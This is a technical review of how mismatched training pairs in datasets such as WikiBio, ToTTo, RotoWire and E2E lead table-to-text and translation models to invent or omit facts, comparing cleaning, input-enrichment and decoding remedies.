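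During training, the method randomly keeps or drops each target word, keeping words with higher confidence scores more often, and the model learns only from the kept words. When the model generates text, the confidence score also shifts its choices toward high-confidence words. For Frank Lino, the mobster whom the standard model had called a criminal defense attorney, the sentence now ends at "is an American".

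Across 500 outputs, the share that raters called faithful rose from 79.6% to 86.8%. Coverage of the table fell from 39.4% to 37.8%, and average length fell from 19.1 to 17.0 tokens. On another base model, Tian and colleagues also deleted words below a strict confidence threshold. That raised faithfulness from 75.6% to 84.8%, but the share of fully fluent sentences fell from 95.2% to 89.6%. When they also made the decoder favor longer sentences, coverage improved but faithfulness fell to 80.8%.

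A faithfulness rate of 79.6% seems high for a standard model when most of the targets contain additions. One reason is that these raters accepted anything supported by either the table or the target, so a lucky guess counted as faithful. Filippova's raters used a stricter standard and gave the confident model a rate of 68%. Decoding probably also helps, since the outputs are about seven tokens shorter than the targets and beam search tends to favor sentences that end before an uncertain detail.

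Tian and colleagues also removed parts of their method one at a time. PARENT precision fell most, from 79.5 to 78.3, when they went back to training on complete targets. The differences are small, but they suggest that unsupported words in the targets cause much of the unfaithful generation. Tian and colleagues, however, attribute the underlying problem to wrong correlations that the model learns between parts of the training data, and expect it to persist even with clean targets.

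### Three decoders in one model

Rebuffel, Roberti and colleagues label words in advance instead of learning a confidence score. A word counts as supported if it appears in the table or often occurs in the dataset alongside one of the table's entries. They average the word scores over each statement within a sentence, so all of "born 29 July 1992" gets the same label. The labels matched human judgments for 87.5% of words but identified only about 60% of the words that people marked as unsupported.

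Their model has three decoders (the parts of the network that produce text), one each for content, hallucination and fluency, and blends their internal states to choose each word. In training, the fluency decoder always has a weight of 0.5. The other 0.5 goes to the content decoder for supported words and to the hallucination decoder for unsupported ones. Users can set the weights when generating text. The best setting was 0.4 for content, 0.1 for hallucination and 0.5 for fluency.

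The share of output words labeled unsupported fell from 4.2% for a standard model to 1.4%, and BLEU barely changed. Raters judged 76.6% of the outputs factual and nearly all of them at least mostly fluent, and the outputs covered as many table cells as the targets did. However, PARENT precision fell slightly, from 79.8 to 79.0.

The 4.2% and 1.4% are probably too low, because plausible guesses are words that often appear with similar tables, and the labels tend to count such words as supported. Shifting more weight to the hallucination decoder lowered precision steeply, but the output soon had almost no resemblance to the targets, because that decoder had never learned to write a whole sentence. Varying the weights is therefore less informative than varying Filippova's tags.

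### Changing the pairs themselves

The same study comes close to testing the claim directly with a simpler experiment. Rebuffel, Roberti and colleagues deleted the words labeled unsupported from the training targets and trained a standard model on what was left. Unsupported words in its outputs fell from 4.2% to 0.7%. Some of that drop is built in, because they used the same labels to choose the deletions and score the outputs, but human raters also found 86.1% of the model's outputs factual, the best result in the study. However, the outputs were less fluent and left out more of the infobox. For a man whose infobox lists him as a professor, historian and encyclopedist, the model wrote only that he "is a professor".

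Filippova had less success with a cruder filter, training on only the cleanest fifth of WikiBio as measured by word overlap. PARENT precision rose only from 75.9 to 76.3, while recall fell by more than four points. This seems to count against the imbalance explanation, but her model had not been pretrained on other text, so losing four-fifths of the data could have hurt it about as much as the cleaner targets helped.

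Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Faithfulness in Open Domain Table-to-text Generation from an Entity-centric View*, ran a fairer comparison. They used WikiPerson, a similar collection with biographies several sentences long, and BART, a model already trained on a large amount of other text. After training on a random 5% of the pairs, BART produced 9.4 unsupported entities per 100 words, such as names, places and dates that match nothing in the table. After training on the cleanest 5%, it produced 1.8 and still covered almost 99% of the table. The two training sets were the same size, so the amount of data can't explain the difference.

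They also left the targets alone and changed the inputs. Their standard BART model received only the table, and raters marked 20.9% of its words as unsupported. Giving the model a plan of which facts to mention, and in what order, reduced this to 15.3%. Also adding the missing entities to the training inputs reduced it to 8.1%. The model had learned to name the entities it received, and at inference it received only those in the table. Its texts were about half as long as the standard model's but still covered nearly every table entry.

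In one experiment, Liu and colleagues trained on first sentences only and removed from the inputs the facts that the targets did not mention. BART's rate of unsupported entities rose from 4.3 to 6.3 per 100 words, even though the targets' rate stayed at 6.0. Liu and colleagues suspect that a decoder with less information behaves more like an open-ended language model. BART also learned to write longer sentences, which may have left more room for unsupported entities.

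### ToTTo and its uncleaned version

ToTTo tests whether careful human editing solves the problem. It has about 121,000 training pairs built from Wikipedia tables other than infoboxes. Parikh and colleagues had annotators delete every phrase that the table did not support, which changed 85.3% of the sentences and cut the average length from 26.6 to 15.9 tokens. The annotators then replaced unclear pronouns with names and repaired the grammar.

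Raters found 93.6% of the finished references faithful, but only 76.2% and 73.6% of the outputs from the two best models. This gap is the main evidence that information imbalance isn't the only cause of unfaithful generation.

Many of the remaining errors look different from the ones on WikiBio, though. Given a 1939 rugby match that Western Province lost 17–6, a model wrote that the team won 17–6. For a motorcycle season with six races, it wrote that there were eight. These sentences contradict the facts instead of adding a new kind of detail, and the imbalance argument doesn't imply that clean targets should prevent that.

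The pairs are also less balanced for models than for annotators, who could see the whole table. The best models received only the highlighted cells, their headers, and context such as the page title. A target may say that a football player set career highs in his last season, which can be verified only by checking the other rows. In a sample of 100 sentences, 12 required background knowledge. *Improving Factual Accuracy of Neural Table-to-Text Output by Addressing Input Problems* (2024) describes ToTTo's inputs as often faulty and cites earlier work that found some necessary cells were not highlighted. But giving the model the entire table lowered BLEU from 43.9 to 26.8, presumably because the model could not find the relevant cells among so many.

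Parikh and colleagues also left out the page title and other context, which makes the imbalance worse because 82% of the sentences depend on the page title. One clean target says that Michael Pillarella plays Tommy in the film *Pizza Bagel*. With the context, the model named Pillarella. Without it, the input no longer identified the actor, and the model gave the role to someone called Harris.

Rebuffel, Roberti and colleagues trained models on ToTTo's original, uncleaned sentences. Raters judged only 20.6% of a standard model's outputs fully factual, compared with 32.4% for a model with Filippova's word-overlap control, 50.0% for one trained on targets with unsupported words deleted, and 55.9% for one with three decoders. Deleting words damaged the grammar, and only 8.8% of that model's sentences were fully fluent, compared with 50.0% for the three-decoder model.

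The 20.6% is not comparable to the 74–76% that Parikh and colleagues found after cleaning, because the better-performing models had first learned from large amounts of other text. The uncleaned sentences also have unclear pronouns and other defects besides unsupported facts. The ratings themselves are uncertain. The reported percentages are all multiples of 1/34, so the sample may have been as small as 34 sentences, and the raters called 79.4% of the uncleaned targets factual even though annotators had cut phrases from most such sentences. The experiment shows that word-level control works better on very noisy data, but it does not show how much of the problem comes from imbalance.

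### Newer models

According to *From Tables to Quantified Statements* (2026), language models now describe tables well without training on pairs of tables and descriptions, but faithfulness remains a central challenge. There is less evidence on how imbalance affects newer models. *An Extensive Evaluation of Factual Consistency in Large Language Models* tested six models, the largest with 13 billion parameters. All were less factually consistent on test examples where the source and reference diverged more, although the larger models were less sensitive to this divergence. *Impact of Model Size on Fine-tuned LLM Performance in Data-to-Text Generation* also found lower scores on more divergent examples. But neither comparison changed the training pairs, and metrics like BLEU fall automatically when a reference contains facts the model could not have known.

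*A Diagnostic Study of Faithfulness in Diffusion Language Models for Table-to-Text Generation* (Merimi, El Marrakchi and Satouf, October 2026) tested LLaDA on ToTTo. LLaDA is an open model with 8 billion parameters that fills in masked words anywhere in a text instead of writing from left to right. The experiment varied how many example tables and descriptions the prompt contained. A separate model scored, from 0 to 1, how well each table supported the description generated from it.

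| Version of LLaDA | Examples in the prompt | BLEU | Support from the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 11.3 | 0.78 |
| Original | 1 | 21.5 | 0.63 |
| Original | 5 | 22.0 | 0.52 |
| Fine-tuned on ToTTo | 1 | 24.2 | 0.36 |

The outputs became more similar to the references but less faithful to the tables. Fine-tuning alone did little harm, since the fine-tuned model still scored 0.73 without examples. Annotators checked 30 outputs per model, generated with three examples in the prompt, and found 47% of the original model's outputs faithful, compared with 27% of the fine-tuned model's. Wrong names or other swapped entities appeared in 40% of the fine-tuned model's outputs.

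These results are surprising for a dataset with clean targets, but the inputs may explain them. Merimi and colleagues kept only the highlighted cells. If they also removed the page titles, most of the example descriptions named a person or thing that the input did not identify, and the model could have learned from them to supply a name. This fits one of their examples well, in which all the models correctly identified the film *Kids in Love* but either invented the actress who played Evelyn or strayed from the table's contents. Another possible explanation, a more mundane one, is that LLaDA stays close to the table's wording when it is given no examples, which earns it a high support score. Repeating the experiment with and without page titles would distinguish between these explanations.

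## Basketball reports written from statistics tables

A basketball report covers two teams and about two dozen players in several hundred words, whereas the first sentence of a biography contains a few facts about one person. Much of the report depends on comparing and adding numbers. A model can get such a report wrong in many ways unrelated to missing information, so the different causes of error need to be separated.

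Most of this research uses RotoWire, which Wiseman and colleagues built from about 4,900 reports that professionals wrote for fans of fantasy basketball, a game scored on players' statistics. The reports average 337 words. The input for each is a box score with the players' statistics and a line score with each team's totals and points by quarter, about 628 records in all. Wiseman and colleagues also collected about 10,900 fan-written reports, but their best model scored only 1.78 BLEU on those, compared with about 14.5 on RotoWire. They suspect the fan reports are too noisy and too often discuss things outside the tables.

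### One report, sentence by sentence

*Studying the Impact of Filling Information Gaps on the Output Quality* (Thomson, Zhao and Sripada, 2020) reprints a RotoWire report on a February 2015 game between the Atlanta Hawks and the Washington Wizards. The table below paraphrases each sentence and sorts its contents.

| Sentence | In the tables | Computable from them | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hawks (41-9) beat the Wizards (31-19) 105–96 on Wednesday | Teams, records, score | | Day |
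| On Monday the Hawks had lost to New Orleans, their first loss of 2015 | | | Everything |
| Jeff Teague was Atlanta's top scorer, with 26 points | Points | Top scorer | |
| Kyle Korver had just 6 points in a team-high 37 minutes | Points, minutes | Team high | |
| Korver had six assists | Assists | | |
| Al Horford has had 20 points and 10 rebounds in three of his last five games | | | Earlier games |
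| The Wizards have lost four in a row, their longest such run this season | This loss | | Earlier games |
| They lost all four by single digits and are 0-3 against Atlanta | | This game's margin | Earlier games |
| John Wall led Washington with 24 points and nine assists | Points, assists | That he led | |
| Bradley Beal had 18 points and 11 rebounds on Monday | | | Everything |
| Beal scored 23 in a game between two of the East's top three teams | Points | | Standings |
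| Washington slowed Korver down but still lost | His 1-for-7 shooting, the result | | His usual scoring |
| Washington plays in Charlotte on Thursday, and Atlanta hosts Golden State on Friday | | | Everything |

Six of the thirteen sentences are mainly about other games, and no model could work out that information from the tables. Other reports mention injuries. In one, Dwight Howard returns after missing 11 games with a knee injury and plays 30 minutes instead of the planned 24. The table lists his 30 minutes but not the injury or the plan.

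Some statements are harder to classify. A report on a game between Oklahoma City and New Orleans gives the half-time score as 57–51. The line score lists only the points for each quarter. A reader can add the first two quarters to get the half-time score, but a model that can't add has to guess it.

### Cutting the reports down to the tables

Wang (2020), in *Revisiting Challenges in Data-to-Text Generation with Fact Grounding*, found that about 40% of the content of RotoWire reports does not map directly to any record in the tables. Wang sorted 157 pieces of this content, taken from 30 reports, by type. Players' and teams' histories made up 44%, and schedules another 21%. About 15% described moments in the game, such as a winning shot with one second left, and another 15% were judgments, such as that a player had carried his team. The remaining 6% were combined totals for several players.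 A model could compute those totals and could base some of the judgments on the statistics, so somewhat less than 40% of the content cannot be derived from the tables.

Wang's remedy was a purified dataset called RotoWire-FG, for "fact grounding". A program matched the numbers in each report to records in the tables, such as 12 points for Channing Frye. It kept each run of sentences about a player or team in which at least one number matched, and deleted the rest. This shortened the average report from 334 words to 206. Wang also added about 2,600 newer games to the dataset and more totals to the inputs, including points by half.

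To isolate the effect of purification, Wang trained three existing models on purified versions of the original reports without changing any other settings. Another program extracted statements from the outputs, such as "Howard, 26, points", and checked them against the tables. The share of correct statements rose from 74.8% to 79.9% for the weakest model, from 87.5% to 91.5% for the second, and from 91.9% to 93.1% for the third.

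The imbalance argument predicts a somewhat different result. The program ignores invented injuries and schedules because the tables have no records of those kinds, so the improvement was in copying facts that were already in the input. Wang's explanation is that ungrounded facts interfere with learning when and where to copy a number. If that is right, additions in the targets can also cause contradictions, since a model that often sees numbers with no match in the table learns less reliably where numbers come from.

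Indirect evidence suggests that the inventions declined too. The outputs became much shorter, but two of the three models stated almost as many table facts as before, so most of what disappeared was probably unsupported. Wang also checked outputs from two models trained on the full RotoWire-FG. About 3% of their sentences were ungrounded, while 12% of one model's sentences and 9% of the other's made wrong claims about the data. It is hard to say how far the ungrounded share had fallen without the same count for models trained on the original reports.

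The purification also missed some unsupported details. One of these models put a game between Cleveland and Philadelphia on Monday, and the other put the same game on Friday. The day usually appears in the same sentence as the final score, so a rule that keeps any passage with a matching number will often keep the day too.

### Adding what the journalists knew

Cutting the targets produces a more faithful model but a less useful report, since readers want to know who plays next. In *SportSett:Basketball*, Thomson, Reiter and Sripada (2020) instead built a database that includes more of what journalists know. It covers every regular-season game in five seasons, with stadiums, locations, individual plays and links to each team's previous and next games. While building it, they found that some games appeared in both the training and test sets of the RotoWire datasets, with reports by different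 journalists.

Thomson, Zhao and Sripada used this database to test the remedy. They trained a recent model with ten random seeds on the usual inputs and ten on enriched ones. The enriched inputs had an entry for the game, with the day and stadium, and an entry for each team's next game. The target reports were the same in both conditions.

Their version of the extraction program could also detect days and upcoming opponents, so it could catch some invented statements that Wang's missed. The share of correct statements rose from about 70% to between 75% and 77%, depending on the rule for when to stop training. BLEU did not change significantly. Only the inputs differed, so this comparison isolates the effect of imbalance better than purification, which also shortens the targets.

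Thomson and colleagues do not report separate scores for days and opponents, so the improvement may not have come from the added facts. The extraction program is also unreliable. Thomson and Reiter (2020) compared a similar version with human fact-checking in *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems* and found that it caught only 34% of wrong numbers and 39% of wrong names.

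Some gaps in the input are also impractical to fill. A phrase like "three of his last five games" reflects one of a huge number of possible combinations of players, statistics and stretches of games. A developer can't list them all, and a model given the raw records would have to do the arithmetic itself. *Neural Data-to-Text Generation with Dynamic Content Planning* (2020) presents another RotoWire model and attributes its remaining factual mistakes to background knowledge missing from the input, such as teams' earlier results and future games, but doesn't test this explanation with an experiment.

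### Charts without their titles

*Tackling Hallucinations in Neural Chart Summarization* (Obaid ul Islam, Škrjanec and colleagues, 2023) tested both remedies on charts and summaries from the website Statista, and also deliberately made the imbalance worse. An earlier system had received the axis labels and values but not the chart's title, which often identifies what the numbers are about. The researchers trained T5, a model already trained on a large amount of text, with and without the title. Adding the title cut an automatic score for contradiction from 67.8 to 23.5.

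They then placed each label next to its value and removed some repetition. They found no contradictions of the chart in 50 summaries from the resulting model, but 18 of the summaries still contained outside information. About as many of the targets did (20 of 50), which fits the mixture argument.

Next, they used a separate language model to score whether the chart data implied each sentence in the targets, and deleted those with low scores. After retraining, only 4 of 50 summaries contained outside information. In a larger human evaluation, the rate of outside information fell from 38% to 17%. The summaries also became shorter, and 28% were a single sentence, so some of the improvement came from writing less.

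Finally, Obaid ul Islam and colleagues took a different dataset whose summaries contained no ungrounded information and inserted sentences generated by GPT-2, an older language model. The number of outputs with outside information rose from 0 to 27 out of 50. The inserted text probably harmed the outputs in other ways too, because 43 of the 50 were repetitive. Even so, invention rose when they added unsupported sentences and fell when they removed them, which is good evidence that such sentences cause invention.

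### Which errors come from missing facts?

In Thomson and Reiter's fact-checking method, three annotators mark every false statement in a report and assign it a type. They judge truth rather than faithfulness to the input table, so a correct guess about a team's next opponent doesn't count as an error.

They defend this choice by arguing that readers want true reports, including reasonable inferences. In *Dealing with hallucination and omission in neural Natural Language Generation*, González-Corbelle, Alonso-Moral and colleagues (2022) give an example from weather forecasting that shows why someone might prefer this standard. A model added hail to a forecast of showers, and a meteorologist rated the addition acceptable because widespread rain can bring occasional hail.

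In *Generation Challenges* (Thomson and Reiter, 2021), annotators checked 60 reports from three RotoWire systems and found 1,214 errors, about 20 per report.

| Type | Errors | Example with the fact missing | Example with the fact available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 474 | A player's total over two games | A miscopied score |
| Word | 334 | Calling the next game an away game | Misusing "double-double" |
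| Name | 317 | Day of the week, next opponent | Naming the wrong player |
| Context | 51 | | Implying that a player is on the other team |
| Not checkable | 37 | Season average so far | |
| Other | 1 | | |

A player has a double-double after reaching ten or more in exactly two of five statistics, such as points and rebounds. The tables contain everything needed to identify one, but the systems misused the term 23 times in the 60 reports.

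Some error types have more than one cause. The 128 wrong days of the week, about a tenth of all errors, clearly come from missing facts. Another 162 errors were wrong team names, which include invented opponents and confusion between the teams that played. The share attributed to missing facts would rise to 29% if it included these, the uncheckable statements and 26 errors in ordinal numbers, which often describe winning or losing streaks. Many of the number errors also concern earlier games, but Thomson and Reiter do not say how many. Missing facts therefore explain a substantial minority of the errors, perhaps more, while miscopying, miscalculation and poor word choice explain much of the rest.

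The position of the errors supports this division. Wrong names became much more common in the last sentence, where reports usually give the next games, but number errors did not. Ending with the schedule is so standard that even Wiseman and colleagues' hand-written template does it, always listing the Bulls as one team's next opponent.

Newer designs also reduced some types of error more than others. *Evaluating factual accuracy in complex data-to-text* (Thomson, Reiter and Sundararajan, 2023) compared 30 reports from each of the three systems with 40 by journalists. The table gives the average number of errors per report.

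| Writer | Number | Name | Word | Not checkable | All types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 system | 10.3 | 6.5 | 6.3 | 1.0 | 24.3 |
| 2019 system | 7.5 | 5.7 | 4.4 | 0.9 | 18.8 |
| 2020 system | 4.7 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 0.8 | 16.8 |
| Journalists | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3.3 | 4.8 |

Between 2017 and 2020, number errors fell by more than half, but name errors fell by only 15%. A better design can help a model find the right number in a table, but it can't supply an opponent's name that the table doesn't include. *Operations Guided Neural Networks* addresses arithmetic errors by giving the model the results of calculations made in advance, which improved fidelity on two sports datasets.

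One figure in the table fits the imbalance argument poorly. Journalists made more than three times as many uncheckable statements as the systems did, but a system that imitated them perfectly would make just as many. Thomson and colleagues suggest that the systems had no data from which to learn such insights. Decoding may also contribute, since decoding rules that favor likely text tend to drop rare remarks, such as one about a player's ambitions, and keep common ones, such as a closing sentence about the next game.

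### Models that never trained on RotoWire

Language models that are prompted, rather than trained on pairs of tables and reports, also make mistakes with game data. In *Input Matters*, Sundararajan, Sripada and Reiter (2025) gave play-by-play records of 30 professional games to two 2024 models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. Each model wrote a separate summary from each of three versions of every record. Annotators found 3,312 errors in the 180 summaries, or about 18 per summary, which is close to the 2020 RotoWire system's error count, although these summaries were longer and the task required more addition.

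This shows that errors in data-to-text generation can occur without imbalance in task-specific training pairs. Like the errors that remained after ToTTo's cleaning, it also suggests that balanced pairs would not be enough to make basketball reports accurate.

But most of the errors were not the kind that imbalance should produce. Wrong numbers, wrong names and objectively wrong words, such as calling a turnover a rebound, made up 89% of Llama's errors and 78% of Qwen's. In nearly all of these cases, the correct fact was presumably in the input. Statements that annotators could not check against the game data, such as a "third straight victory", made up only about 1%. Wrong days of the week alone accounted for a tenth of the RotoWire systems' errors. The comparison is rough, because the inputs and error categories differed and the prompts set explicit limits on the output. Still, the difference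 is what one would expect if RotoWire's reports had taught models to add details like days and schedules.

The prompted models may be partly subject to the same influence. Their general training data probably included many sports reports, and they also produced stock phrases such as "pivotal moment". But if any text in a model's training data can count as an imbalanced target, the explanation becomes very hard to test.

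The three input versions point to another cause. All came from the same game logs, but one kept the original descriptions of plays, one arranged them in rows, and one used JSON, a format that labels and nests each piece of data. With the original descriptions, Llama made 7.1 errors per 100 words and Qwen made 6.0. With JSON, both made about 2.2 or fewer, even though the input was more than five times as long. The models' training and the games were the same in each case, but the amount of usable information in the input differed.

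A stronger test would be to fine-tune one of these models on the original RotoWire pairs and another copy on the same reports with enriched inputs, then have both versions write from tables with no schedule. If imbalance is a cause, the first version should invent upcoming games more often. The second might still invent some, because it would have learned to close with a sentence about the next game but would have no schedule to copy from.

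## Adding and removing mismatched pairs on purpose: restaurant descriptions and translation

The E2E dataset of restaurant descriptions is simple enough for researchers to correct most of its mismatches and retrain the same models. Each input lists up to eight facts about a restaurant, such as its price range and area, and crowdworkers wrote roughly eight descriptions per input. The task was to express every fact, but up to 40% of the descriptions leave something out or add something.

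In one input, Cotto is a coffee shop that serves English food for less than £20, has a low customer rating, and is in the riverside area near the Portland Arms. One crowdworker left out the price and put Cotto in the city center. Another called it cheap and gave it one star, but left out the food and the area.

### Correcting the inputs

Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser (2019), in *Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation*, kept the descriptions and corrected the inputs to match them. A script searched each description for the eight kinds of fact, using hand-written text patterns, and rewrote the input accordingly. For the city-center description of Cotto, it removed the price and changed the area. The same script measured the mismatch:

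slot error rate = (added + missing + wrong facts) ÷ facts in the input

The rate was 17.7% for the original training pairs. A manual check of 200 corrected pairs still found errors in 39 of them, affecting about 4% of the facts.

Dušek and colleagues then trained two systems, TGen and SC-LSTM, on the original pairs and on the corrected pairs. TGen writes several candidate descriptions with beam search, and a reranker picks the one whose facts seem to match the input best. SC-LSTM has internal gates that control which facts it expresses. They also tested TGen without the reranker and with an ideal reranker that used the script. To separate the effects of the two kinds of error, they trained TGen on pairs with only the omissions corrected and on pairs with only the additions corrected.

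The table gives errors on the original test set as percentages of the facts in the inputs, averaged over five training runs.

| Training inputs | System | Added | Missing | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | TGen, no reranker | 0.06 | 15.77 | 0.11 | 15.94 |
| Original | TGen | 0.14 | 4.11 | 0.03 | 4.27 |
| Original | TGen, ideal reranker | 0.04 | 1.75 | 0.01 | 1.80 |
| Original | SC-LSTM | 2.79 | 18.90 | 9.79 | 31.51 |
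| Corrected | TGen, no reranker | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.97 |
| Corrected | TGen | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Corrected | TGen, ideal reranker | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Corrected | SC-LSTM | 3.85 | 17.39 | 8.12 | 29.37 |
| Only omissions corrected | TGen, no reranker | 0.14 | 2.26 | 0.22 | 2.61 |
| Only omissions corrected | TGen | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.53 |
| Only omissions corrected | TGen, ideal reranker | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.24 |
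| Only additions corrected | TGen, no reranker | 0.01 | 13.08 | 0.00 | 13.09 |
| Only additions corrected | TGen | 0.04 | 3.04 | 0.00 | 3.09 |
| Only additions corrected | TGen, ideal reranker | 0.00 | 1.44 | 0.00 | 1.45 |

The study reports that cleaning the data improves semantic correctness by "up to 97%". That figure is for TGen with its usual reranker, whose error rate fell from 4.27% to 0.12%. Without the reranker, cleaning cut the error rate by 94% to 0.97%, which is still lower than the 4.27% TGen reached with the reranker and uncleaned data.

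Nearly all of this improvement was in missing facts, which were much more common than added ones. TGen's missing facts fell from 4.11% to 0.02%, while its added facts fell only from 0.14% to 0.10%. Without the reranker, added facts rose. People also checked 100 of TGen's outputs for each kind of training input. They found 22 missing facts after training on the original pairs, none after training on the corrected pairs, and no added facts in either case.

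The 97% figure is therefore good evidence that a model learns to leave out facts when its training targets do, but it is little evidence about whether additions in the targets cause additions in the output. SC-LSTM hardly improved, so corrected pairs are of little use to a model that handles its input badly. Dušek and colleagues suspect that SC-LSTM depends too much on replacing names and values with placeholders.

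### When only the additions changed

The original test set gives a model few chances to add facts, because its inputs average 6.9 facts and many already contain all eight. Dušek and colleagues also tested TGen on a corrected test set, whose inputs average about 6.3 facts. The next table gives the number of facts added on the corrected set, whose inputs contain 11,547 facts in total.

| Training inputs | No reranker | Usual reranker | Ideal reranker |
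|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 39.4 | 45.6 | 23.6 |
| Only omissions corrected | 49.4 | 42.8 | 24.0 |
| Only additions corrected | 2.2 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| Fully corrected | 19.0 | 7.8 | 1.8 |

As the imbalance argument predicts, correcting only the additions reduced invented facts on this test set by 87% to 97%, whereas correcting only the omissions made no consistent difference to them. The second result doesn't support Dušek and colleagues' statement that correcting the omissions reduced additions as well as omissions.

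TGen with its usual reranker also left out slightly fewer facts (374 instead of 415), so shorter outputs don't explain its drop either. Without the reranker, TGen left out more facts than before, so some of that drop may come from writing less.

The effect is large in relative terms, but inventions were rare to begin with, at about 0.4% of the facts. The script can detect only additions of the eight listed kinds, so if a model added that a restaurant had live music, the script wouldn't count it. Within those eight kinds the script was reliable, with only two mistakes in the 400 outputs that people checked.

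### A model that corrects the inputs

Hand-written patterns work only for a narrow subject like restaurants. In *A Simple Recipe towards Reducing Hallucination in Neural Surface Realisation*, Nie, Yao and colleagues (2019) trained a language-understanding model to do the same job. For each kind of fact, the model compares the description with every possible value, including "none", and picks the best match.

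This model has to learn from the same mismatched pairs that it will correct. Nie and colleagues first trained it on all the pairs and had it produce a new input for each description. They then kept the 40% of new inputs with the highest model confidence, removed the less certain facts from those, and trained it again on the result. After several rounds, it rewrote the inputs for the whole training set. The share of mismatched training pairs fell from 35.5% to 16.3%.

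They trained a plain generator on the original and the rewritten pairs. The share of its outputs with a missing or contradicted fact fell from 69.4% to 2.1%. Rewriting the inputs without the repeated rounds reduced it only to 28.9%. These figures exclude additions, which human annotators counted in a sample of 100 test cases.

| Judgment of the output | Original pairs | Rewritten pairs |
|---|---|---|
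| All facts correct, none added | 44.1% | 93.9% |
| Facts missing | 50.7% | 3.4% |
| Facts added | 4.0% | 2.7% |
| Facts contradicted | 0.7% | 0.0% |

Again, most of the gain came from fewer omissions, and a check of the pairs helps explain why. In 24% of the original test pairs, the description left out facts from the input, but in none did it add any. The imbalance in the E2E data is therefore mostly of a kind that wouldn't teach a model to invent facts. The rewriting introduced a little of the opposite imbalance because the language-understanding model missed some facts in the descriptions. In about 5% of the rewritten test pairs, the description contained facts missing from the input.

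Nie and colleagues warn that their method assumes a moderate level of noise, and they don't expect it to work on data like RotoWire. A model can recover a restaurant's price from a description because the input has a field for prices, but a RotoWire table has no field for injuries. The experiment by Obaid ul Islam and colleagues, who inserted unsupported sentences into clean chart summaries, is still the better one for studying invention on a larger scale.

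### Mixing clean and unclean datasets

Clean pairs are scarce, so a developer may want to add other datasets to a small clean one. In *uFACT*, Anders, Coca and Byrne (2022) tested whether the added datasets need to be clean too. Their main dataset was WebNLG, whose inputs are three-part facts such as "Einstein, job, physicist". They fine-tuned T5 on WebNLG alone or together with two other datasets, one covering subjects such as books and cars and the other containing dialogue about video games. Each dataset had an unfiltered version and a version filtered for faithfulness. A tag at the start of each input identified its dataset.

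| WebNLG pairs | Other two datasets | PARENT score |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | None | 33.3 |
| Unfiltered | Filtered | 37.5 |
| Unfiltered | Unfiltered | 38.1 |
| Filtered | None | 43.6 |
| Filtered | Filtered | 44.5 |
| Filtered | Unfiltered | 46.0 |

Filtering WebNLG raised the score by ten points even though it removed four-fifths of the pairs. Filtering the other datasets did not help, perhaps because the unfiltered versions contained more examples of fluent writing.

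The mixture argument can explain this. A model learns what writers tend to add for a given kind of input, and both the tags and the input formats differ between datasets, so the model can learn to add details for one dataset and not for another. The tags alone can't explain the result, since removing them lowered one version of the PARENT score by 2.4 points but raised another by 0.8. Anders and colleagues used only automatic metrics, so it is uncertain how many invented details the filtering prevented.

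Unfaithful text can also be useful if training treats it as wrong. In *R2D2*, Nan, Flores and colleagues (2022) took correct sentences about tables and swapped in wrong names, such as that of another Assyrian king from the same column. They trained T5 to detect the swaps and to give the wrong names a low probability. On a dataset of questions about tables, the share of answers that an automatic checker accepted rose from 74.8% to 77.9%. Nan and colleagues regard picking the wrong name from the input as a primary source of unfaithful text. In their experiments, names that appeared in neither the table nor the reference were rare. Better-matched pairs would do little to stop a model from confusing two names that are both in the table.

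### Mismatch by accident

A translator normally needs no facts beyond the source text, so most mismatched pairs in translation are accidents. Web-crawling programs collect pages in two languages and match their sentences, often wrongly. Khayrallah and Koehn (2018), in *On the Impact of Various Types of Noise on Neural Machine Translation*, examined 200 German–English pairs from one such collection before filtering. Only 23% were acceptable, and in 41% the two sentences were not translations of each other. According to *How to Learn in a Noisy World?* (2024), more than half of the pairs in two already filtered collections are noisy, and misalignment is the main problem there too.

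A model can learn less from these accidents than from a journalist's extra facts. If a share ε of the pairs have a target drawn at random from other pairs, the best possible model learns:

p(y | x) = (1 − ε) × p_correct(y | x) + ε × p(y)

Here p(y) is how often the sentence y appears as a target overall. Even if ε is 40%, the random part is spread over so many sentences that each has a tiny probability. Random sampling would still produce an unrelated sentence 40% of the time, but a decoder that searches for likely text should rarely output one. Extra facts in biographies and sports reports are different because their type and position are regular. A model can learn that a college follows "played in college at", or that a basketball report ends with the next game, and apply this to any new input.

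### Why regularity matters more than amount

Khayrallah and Koehn tested random and regular mismatches by adding bad pairs to a clean German–English training set. They made the random mismatches by shuffling the sentences on one side, and the regular ones by using the German sentence itself as the English "translation". The table shows BLEU scores, with the added pairs given as a percentage of the clean ones.

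| Added pairs | 0% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | 27.2 | 26.5 | 26.5 | 26.3 | 26.1 | 25.3 |
| Copied | 27.2 | 17.6 | 11.2 | 5.6 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

With as many shuffled pairs as clean ones, the score fell by only 1.9 points. Adding 5% copied pairs lowered it by almost 10 points. With 20% copied pairs, the model left 60% of the test sentences entirely in German. Older statistical systems, which assemble translations from stored phrases, lost only 2.9 points with as many copied pairs as clean ones.

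Even if copied pairs are rare in the training data, a copy could be the model's most likely output. Adding copied pairs equal to 5% of the original data makes them about 4.8% of the training set. A model that learned this share exactly would give the German copy of any sentence a probability of about 4.8%. Many good translations would share the remaining probability. If the best one had an average probability of 80% per token and was 20 tokens long, its total probability would be 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%. A search for the most likely whole sentence would then choose the copy. This fits a finding cited by Khayrallah and Koehn that copies were overrepresented in beam search output and that wider beams made the problem worse. They also observed that their models improved early in training and then got worse, which suggests overfitting to the copied pairs.

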